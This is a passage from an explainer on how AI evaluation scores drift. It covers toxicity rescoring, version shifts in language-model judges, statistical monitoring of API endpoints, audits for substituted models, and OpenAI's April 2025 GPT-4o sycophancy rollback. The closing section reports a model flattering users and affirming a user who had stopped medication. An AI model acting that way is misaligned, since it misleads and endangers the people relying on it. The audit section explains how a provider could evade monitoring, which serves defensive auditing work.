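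Rescoring works only if the researcher repeats the original procedure exactly, and the details are easy to miss. Perspective scores both the whole text and parts of it. The RealToxicityPrompts procedure uses the whole-text score, while HELM used the score of the first part. HELM also counted identical continuations once but still divided by five. For these reasons, Pozzobon and colleagues warn against comparing HELM's toxicity numbers with those in papers that followed the original procedure, even if the same judge scored both.

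### Old baselines and old prompt scores

Researchers who propose a way to make models less toxic usually compare it with earlier methods. Running those methods again takes time and money, so they often copy the results from an earlier paper. In 2022, Zonghan Yang and colleagues published UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model's word probabilities as it generates text. They took their baseline results from a 2021 paper on another method, DExperts.

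When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's stored text only months after publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. They found no announcement from Perspective that would explain such a large difference. If a team scored a new method at 25 percent in 2023 and copied UDDIA's published 33.2 percent as the baseline, it would report an improvement of more than 8 points. But if both were scored with the same version of Perspective, the new method would be slightly worse than UDDIA.

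The rescored baselines had improved too, but by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues placed the methods on a scale from 0 for the least toxic to 1 for the most toxic. On expected maximum toxicity, rescoring moved UDDIA 0.11 toward the most toxic end and moved DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, 0.15 toward the least toxic end. The original comparison had therefore made UDDIA look better than it should have and DAPT look worse, and no single correction to the old scores could have fixed both errors.

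Outdated prompt scores cause a less obvious error. Many researchers score their model's new continuations but keep the prompt scores that came with RealToxicityPrompts, so they sort the prompts with one version of the API and score the continuations with another. Suppose the old version labeled 200 prompts toxic, but half are harmless sentences like the one about arthropods. A model writes something toxic after 60 of the 100 offensive prompts and 5 of the 100 harmless ones, which gives a toxicity probability of 32.5 percent. If the researcher also rescores the prompts, the new version removes the harmless ones from the toxic group and the figure rises to 60 percent.

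Pozzobon and colleagues found this pattern in real results. Rescoring only the continuations made models look less toxic, and rescoring the prompts as well raised the numbers again, especially for toxic prompts. For Aleph Alpha's `luminous-supreme`, the toxic fraction on toxic prompts was 0.085 both in HELM and with rescored continuations, but 0.117 with rescored prompts too. An author who mixes old and new scores may therefore understate a model's toxicity without noticing.

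### What authors can do, and what the operator promised

Pozzobon and colleagues advise publishing the model's text along with its scores and the date of scoring. Anyone making a comparison should rescore the earlier text, or assume the published scores are out of date if the text isn't available. For a leaderboard, they recommend a fixed control set that the maintainers rescore each time they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model and mark or remove any result they can't update.

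They also ask operators to number their versions and tell users about updates. Perspective's operators did neither consistently. They had an announcement group, but said there that they couldn't notify users of every model update and that scores might change without notice. Researchers also couldn't request a dated snapshot of the model.

Researchers will soon be unable to follow the most important part of this advice. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen as AI has advanced. It stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026.

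After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score or score a new model on the same scale as the old ones. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored about 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and released the results. Perspective doesn't report its version, so they recorded the time of each query. Researchers can use the archive to compare a replacement judge with Perspective on the same texts, but it won't include scores for text that a model writes in 2027.

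No one will be able to reproduce the original scores, but some comparisons will remain testable. If two teams published their models' continuations, anyone can score both sets with a different grader and check whether the model reported as less toxic still scores lower.

Hartmann and colleagues don't think any existing classifier is a good replacement. Detoxify is free to download, so researchers can keep using the same version, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but researchers access it through an alias, `omni-moderation-latest`, so they would again depend on a classifier that can change without notice.

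### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a general-purpose language model to score text according to written instructions. This adds two difficulties. The model may score the same text differently each time, and providers replace these models quickly. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score the same 977 Portuguese school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in all five the average score shifted between versions by more than chance would explain.

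| Change of judge | Change in average essay score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that graded essays with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next would have seen a large drop in scores even if the students wrote equally well. Checking the correlation with human scores, a common test, would not have revealed the problem, because a shift that affects all essays alike does not change the correlation. It was 0.51 for the old version and 0.53 for the new one.

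The differences can be even larger when the judge makes a yes-or-no decision. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked 20 models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with a later version of Claude Opus than with an earlier one. On 60 papers, the drop between two Gemini models was 53 points.

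Guo also measured how much the verdicts varied between runs of the same version. In a smaller sample, 15 of 22 papers went from acceptable to unacceptable between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and none went the other way. Running either version a second time changed the verdict on only one paper. Even when told that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent.

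This is partly because the newer version finds more to criticize. After another model rewrote the reviews in neutral language, the Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model checked the weaknesses against a sample of the papers and found most of them justified for both versions. The newer version is stricter and may well read more carefully, but a cutoff chosen for the old version no longer means the same thing.

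*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows that newer judges are not always stricter, so researchers can't allow for a version change by assuming that they are. Zhang and Yang ran fixed copies of models with downloadable weights, which rules out a hidden update during the test. On a pool of research proposals, Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was perhaps slightly stricter than Gemma 3, but the difference could be chance.

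Mistral Small 3.2 failed in a different way, giving 93 percent of the proposals the same score although it wrote a specific justification for each one. Switching from version 3.1 to 3.2 changed 59 percent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 percent.

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a simple model. The score that version $v$ gives to a text $x$ is

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\right)$$

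Here $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ is the weight given to each, $b_v$ is general leniency, and $g_v$ converts the total into a score. If only $b_v$ changes, the texts keep their order and a researcher can convert old scores into new ones. If $w_v$ changes, some texts change order and the researcher has to rescore everything. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, as with Mistral, the scores contain almost no information and the researcher shouldn't use the new judge for that task. Perspective's updates fit the case where $w_v$ changes, since a few kinds of harmless sentence lost nearly all of their toxicity score while some swearing scored higher than before.

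A larger or newer judge isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four datasets. Among Qwen3 models of increasing size, only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement, and no step between successive MiniMax releases did.

None of these results shows a provider silently changing a language-model judge, because the researchers compared models with different names. Sunkavalli also had each judge score 12 fixed essays at intervals to catch hidden changes. These checks found no drift in the models in the table, though Sonnet 4 stopped answering partway through because its provider had restricted access. A team that requests its judge through an alias could still encounter such a shift mid-experiment.

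The three studies with detailed results also used essays, papers and proposals, not answers to harmful requests, so the size of the shifts may not carry over to safety tests. Zhang and Yang found that even the Mistral failure was specific to the task, since the same model could still tell good from bad in code review. Noise is a problem in safety tests too. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) warns that software that reports a single run's verdict can present noise as a safety property, and recommends reporting how often graders disagree.

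Rescoring a fixed set of texts can reveal a change in the judge if the set is large enough. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays would usually have been enough to catch four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions needed about 100. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds human scores and applies the idea to companies that monitor a product continuously. If the product's average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, the current judge regularly rescores some old answers that people have already graded. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge has changed.

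Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

A team that checks continuously needs special statistics. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm each time, and the overall risk grows if the team repeats it after every new answer. Li found that this common practice raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the simulated cases in which nothing had changed. The alternative treats the evidence as winnings from a series of bets against the assumption that the judge is unchanged. Someone who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. A team can therefore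 check the total after every answer and raise an alarm when it passes a preset limit, without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

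## Monitoring live endpoints for changes

Rescoring can expose a changed judge because the stored text stays the same. A researcher can check any endpoint in a similar way, by sending it a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and comparing the new answers with the old ones. *ChatLog* used daily questions in this way. But an unchanged model's answers vary too, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be chance.

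Statisticians call this a *two-sample test*. One sample contains answers from an earlier date, and the other recent answers to the same prompts. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the endpoint gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ at the earlier date, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability now. The researcher assumes that $P = Q$, meaning that nothing has changed, and calculates the *p-value*, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the samples. If the p-value falls below a preset limit, often 5 percent, the researcher concludes that the endpoint has changed. A good test has high *power*, which is the share of real changes that it detects, and raises few false alarms.

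Monitoring also has to be cheap. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but it cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Three other methods are designed to get more information from fewer or shorter answers.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each containing the start of a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Each sample contained an average of 10 answers per prompt.

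The test compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let $\bar{k}_{PP}$ be the average count for two answers from the first sample, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average for two from the second, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average for one from each. The test statistic, an estimate of the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

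Suppose two answers from March match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from September, but a March answer and a September answer match at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the endpoint hadn't changed, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to 0.

The researcher can use a *permutation test* to check whether 6 is too large to be chance. This involves pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two new groups and recalculating the statistic, many times over. The p-value is the share of random splits that give 6 or more. The test works because the dates on the answers are interchangeable if the endpoint hasn't changed.

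Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantized models and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The median power was 77.4 percent, but it varied widely between models. The test always detected 8-bit quantization of Meta's Llama 3 70B, but detected it only 8 percent of the time in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate. Quantization may have altered the smaller model's answers less.

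The earlier sample doesn't have to come from the endpoint itself. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can run an authentic copy and compare it with a commercial service. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues did this for 31 endpoints run by nine companies, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper says that the team didn't share the research with any of the companies before publishing it.)

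Some of the differences were large. By this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may still have been serving Llama, but at a lower temperature than the one requested, which could make its answers less varied. In the paper's examples, three of Perplexity's answers to one prompt gave the same publisher and year for a book, while the original model's answers varied.

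A simpler approach reduces each text to one number, such as its word count. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They compared the resulting numbers with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40 percent of the old texts and 55 percent of the new ones have under 100 words, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points.

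Word count worked at least as well as more elaborate measures of style. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it usually revealed a 3-percentage-point difference in the share written by a newer OpenAI model. This could help catch an update that a provider is rolling out gradually. But 11,000 texts is a lot to collect, and the two models wrote texts of quite different lengths, so a subtler update would be harder to find.

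Dima and colleagues also tested a hidden edit to a system prompt. They told Llama 3 70B to ignore a statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" and had it write 3,000 book reviews. The reviews looked ordinary, but their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Oddly, telling the model to ignore a statement that it was the brightest and happiest also lowered the average, to 0.48. Both changes were far too large to be chance, but a reader of a few reviews would probably have missed them.

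### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A sampled token gives little information about the probabilities behind it, but some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues propose *log-probability tracking*, which sends the letter "x", requests a single token in reply, and records these log probabilities.

Because these values fluctuate slightly, the method compares averages. Let $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in the first sample, $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ its average in the second, and $n$ the number of different tokens in the two samples. The statistic is the average size of the difference:

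$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

Suppose an endpoint returns only two tokens, and a researcher sends four requests on Monday and four on Friday.

| Token | Monday | Friday | Monday average | Friday average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
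| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| "Hi" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 | −1.20 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so $S$ = 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9 percent, and the researcher would conclude at the 5 percent level that the endpoint had changed. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from 61 to 55 percent and that of "Hi" has risen from 30 to 37 percent, a shift too small for eight sampled words to reveal.

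A prompt of one meaningless letter is enough to detect a change because most updates, including fine-tuning and quantization, alter weights throughout the model, which slightly changes its response to nearly everything. Chauvin and colleagues compared prompts of different lengths and found that the longest improved accuracy by only about 1 percentage point over the shortest.

The main obstacle is access. When they tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 23 percent returned log probabilities. Anthropic's API didn't offer them at all in March 2025, according to a survey by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

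### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text. A *border input* is a prompt for which the model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied, so a tiny change in the weights can change which one is more likely.

Low temperature magnifies the effect. Suppose only two tokens are possible and let $g$ be the gap between their logits. The softmax formula then gives the first token a probability of

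$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

With an exact tie, the gap $g$ is 0 and each token appears half the time at any temperature above 0. If an update raises $g$ to 0.01, the first token's share at $T = 1$ goes from 50 to 50.2 percent, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At $T = 0.01$ it goes to 73 percent, and at $T = 0.001$ to more than 99.99 percent. A handful of replies is then enough to detect the update, because an endpoint that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one.

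An ordinary prompt becomes less useful at low temperature. If the gap was already 1, the first token wins practically every time at $T = 0.01$, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With two tokens, their measure of signal relative to sampling noise comes down to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,d^2$$

where $d$ is how strongly the update moves the gap. In a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit as $T$ approaches 0. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-|g|/T}$, faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to 0.

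Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers, but they are common enough in practice, which the B3IT team attributes to rounding and the fluctuations described earlier. To find them, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. It then samples each border input 50 times to establish its normal mix of answers.

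At each later check, the method sends five border inputs three times each and compares the new mix of answers with the old one. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged endpoint will still give three identical answers to an input a quarter of the time. It will do so for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks, so using several inputs greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm.

B3IT needs control over the temperature, which providers are starting to take away, so researchers can't use it as designed on Anthropic's newer models.

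### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They started with five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. They trained some versions further on between 1 and 512 conversations. In others, they removed a fraction of the weights or added random noise to them.

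They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a method gives a higher score to a comparison between an original and an altered model than to a comparison between two samples from the original. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Besides Model Equality Testing, they tried a conventional benchmark, 100 algebra questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU.

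| Method | AUC | 95 percent interval | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one answer to each prompt every hour. Each test compared two samples of ten answers per prompt, so collecting a new sample at this rate would take ten hours.

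The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower price. It is also much better at detecting very small changes. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 when half of the weights were missing, compared with about 6 percent for the algebra questions and a tenth of a percent for log-probability tracking. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and changes the weights far less than ordinary training does.

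Model Equality Testing scores low partly because TinyChange concentrates on small changes. Gao and colleagues found that their test almost always detected when one model had replaced another, though its power was somewhat lower between members of the Llama family. The older test is therefore better for detecting model swaps than its AUC suggests.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on nine models in an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative at a similar cost, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, scored 0.61. It could reach 0.88, but for $67 a year. B3IT scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. These results need confirmation on commercial services, because the same researchers designed the benchmark and both winning methods, and none of the models was larger than 9 billion parameters.

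Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73 percent of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76 percent after 2,000. Including endpoints that answer only after some reasoning, which costs extra, raised the figure to 78 percent. They left out the most expensive models by excluding endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. Border inputs for one model were almost useless for another, so researchers have to search again for each model.

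### Changes on commercial endpoints

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints from 10 providers. They sent hourly requests for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million replies. Some endpoints were added late or dropped out, so they monitored each one for just under three months on average.

They used a much stricter rule than in the laboratory because they could not check which alarms were real. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift from Monday to Friday in the example above had an $S$ of 0.15, so it would not have counted.

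Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
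| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The overall rate is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The ranking of providers is much less certain. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 1.0 to 4.2 a year if changes occur independently. Two of the changes were also double-counted, since they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

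Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. A fairer comparison uses rates, counting OpenAI, xAI and Azure as serving closed models and the other seven providers as serving open ones. This split also attributes 34 changes to open models, and gives a rate of about 1.1 changes a year for open models and 0.3 for closed ones. Researchers can keep an authentic copy of an open-weight model, but a hosting company may still change how it runs the model from month to month.

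The method detected no changes at OpenAI's endpoints, which is the closest thing to a direct test of the company's promise that dated versions stay fixed. The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions couldn't test that promise directly. One of the endpoints, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, showed no detected change between June and December 2025. Over the same months, the method did detect a change in GPT-4o served by Microsoft's Azure. A model's developer and a company that hosts the model may update their systems at different times.

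But finding no changes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose each endpoint changes at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a year. The chance of seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is $e^{-6.9\lambda}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the data don't rule out at the 95 percent level:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{6.9} \approx 0.43$$

An OpenAI endpoint could still undergo a detectable change about every 2.3 years. This calculation assumes that the 19 endpoints change independently. If OpenAI updated its serving stack for all of them at once, 19 endpoints without a detected change would provide little more evidence than one. Observation averaged only 0.36 years per endpoint, so the data would then be consistent with about eight such updates a year. The bound covers only changes large enough to trigger the strict alarm rule.

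To check the alarms, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The B3IT team watched 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, on January 29, 2026, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the larger study, but the two studies used different endpoints, methods and alarm rules, and 23 days is a short period for estimating a yearly rate.

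*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distance between the old and new lists. It then adds up the evidence over time, much as the betting method for judges does. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

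Stability Monitor also showed how much a model's stability can depend on its host. In November 2025 it tracked the same model, Kimi K2, at several providers. It found no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every check at DeepInfra raised an alarm. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours, and more plausibly spread requests over machines that behaved differently. Researchers have no stable behavior to compare with when they test an endpoint like this.

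### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods can identify the cause of a change, as the Parasail case shows. Stability Monitor's alarm was correct, but the weights may not have changed. The methods also can't show whether a change was silent. For that, someone has to compare the date of the alarm with the provider's announcements, as the B3IT team did with Together AI's changelog.

An alarm also does not show how much the endpoint's useful behavior has changed. One suspected change at Chutes altered the text of the returned tokens but not their probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Conversely, a small shift in probabilities after the letter "x" could accompany a large shift in the refusal rate. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39 percent of the variation in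 accuracy differences on programming problems. Log-probability tracking is therefore best used as a trigger for rerunning the measurement the researcher cares about.

Monitoring can also miss real changes, which is a particular problem in safety research. Methods that look only at the first token will miss a change that begins later in the answer, such as an adjustment that makes the model stop sooner. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, since most updates also affect the first token. But their argument covers changes to the model, not to the filters and routers around it. A new input filter that blocks only dangerous requests would not block the prompt "x", so the log probabilities would stay the same while the refusal rate on harmful prompts jumped. These methods would also miss a router that sends only sensitive questions to another model. A team that monitors a safety result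 should therefore include some of its own test prompts.

Monitoring can also be slow to detect small changes and can miss gradual ones. Stability Monitor detected a new model, a new version, quantization and different serving software at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The rule in the 189-endpoint study compares one day with the next, so it might never have detected an update that a provider introduced slowly over several weeks.

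The results are also weak evidence about endpoints outside the samples. None of the 189 endpoints belonged to Anthropic or Google. The B3IT search covered more providers but left out expensive endpoints. A researcher who uses a costly new model can't assume that it changes 0.86 times a year, or as rarely as OpenAI's endpoints seemed to in 2025.

### Auditing for substituted models

The methods described so far assume that the provider isn't trying to deceive anyone. Cai and colleagues test which audits would detect a provider that charges for a large model but saves money by serving a smaller or quantized one. They don't show that any company does this on purpose.

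Asking a model to identify itself is nearly useless. Models often named their family and developer correctly, but fewer than 5 percent of direct questions about size or quantization got a reliable answer. A provider can also change the reply with one line in the system prompt. When Cai and colleagues told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Llama, the models usually said they were, although some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

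Classifiers trained to recognize a model's style also fail to detect quantization. In earlier research, such classifiers told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, using 10,000 texts per version, accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, no better than chance. This fits the TinyChange results, in which small changes were barely detectable in the text but clear in the log probabilities.

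A dishonest provider has other options. It can send only some requests to the cheap model, which dilutes the evidence. If the substitute answers 20 percent of requests, the auditor sees the mixture

$$P_{\text{mixed}}(y \mid x) = 0.8\,P_{\text{real}}(y \mid x) + 0.2\,P_{\text{cheap}}(y \mid x)$$

and every difference between the two models shrinks to a fifth of its size. As a rough rule, detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many samples. The provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send those to the real model. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot too. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the discovery of such a trick would damage a company more than an undisclosed update would.

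One defense is to make the audit look like normal use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a method that can use ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API and, according to a summary in *DiFR* (2025), typically 100 from an authentic local copy of the model. The auditor scores every answer using the copy's probabilities and records where the API's answer ranks among the local ones. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. If the API's answers tend to rank near one end over many prompts, the model behind the API differs from the copy. The auditor needs the model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as Claude and GPT.

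For closed models, the auditor can use an endpoint they trust as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses this approach to audit *relays*, businesses that resell access to other companies' models. It tests 16 models, including several from the Claude and GPT families, and tries to estimate what share of requests a relay sends to a substitute model. But if the trusted endpoint has changed since the auditor sampled it, an honest relay will appear to be substituting models.

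Cai and colleagues conclude that log probabilities give stronger evidence than text, but too few services provide them. In the longer term they favor *trusted execution environments*, hardware that can certify which program and weights it is running. This would replace statistical inference with something closer to proof, but it would run somewhat slower and the provider would have to agree to install it. Purely mathematical proofs are further from practical use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that needs several minutes to prove a single result from a model with 13 billion parameters.

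## The April 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy update and its rollback

Outside monitoring can detect that an endpoint has changed, but usually only the provider knows why. In spring 2025, OpenAI explained one such change in unusual detail. It had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short statement from the week of the rollback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, is much longer.

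### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. That day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality (Neowin, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025).

Users soon began sharing examples of the new personality. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, chose as his favorite a Reddit post in which a user asked about a plan to sell "shit on a stick" and ChatGPT called it genius. In a more worrying example, reported by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

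By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior wasn't acceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI switched free users first, and on Tuesday afternoon Altman said he hoped paid users would follow later that day, according to Fortune.

| Dates in 2025 | What ChatGPT served as GPT-4o |
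|---|---|
| Until April 24 | The previous version |
| April 24 to 25 | A mixture, as the new version rolled out |
| April 25 to late on April 27 | The new version |
| Late on April 27 to April 28 | The new version with an edited system prompt |
| April 28 to 29 | A mixture, as the previous version returned |
| From about April 29 | The previous version |

A screenshot from that week is hard to interpret without knowing exactly when it was taken and, for the last two days, whether the user had a paid account.

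The rollback may not have removed the whole problem. In a post late on Sunday, quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which would include the one from March 27 as well as the latest. If he was right, the restored version probably kept some of the sycophancy. OpenAI also didn't say whether Sunday's edit to the system prompt stayed in place, so ChatGPT may not have been exactly as it was on April 23.

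### How several improvements could add up to a fault

OpenAI made each new version of GPT-4o by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on examples of good responses and then using *reinforcement learning*. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* rates them, and training makes the highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

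OpenAI hasn't published the formula that combines these ratings, but the simplest possibility is a weighted sum. If $r_k(x,y)$ is the rating that signal $k$ gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that signal, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. This signal can reward flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

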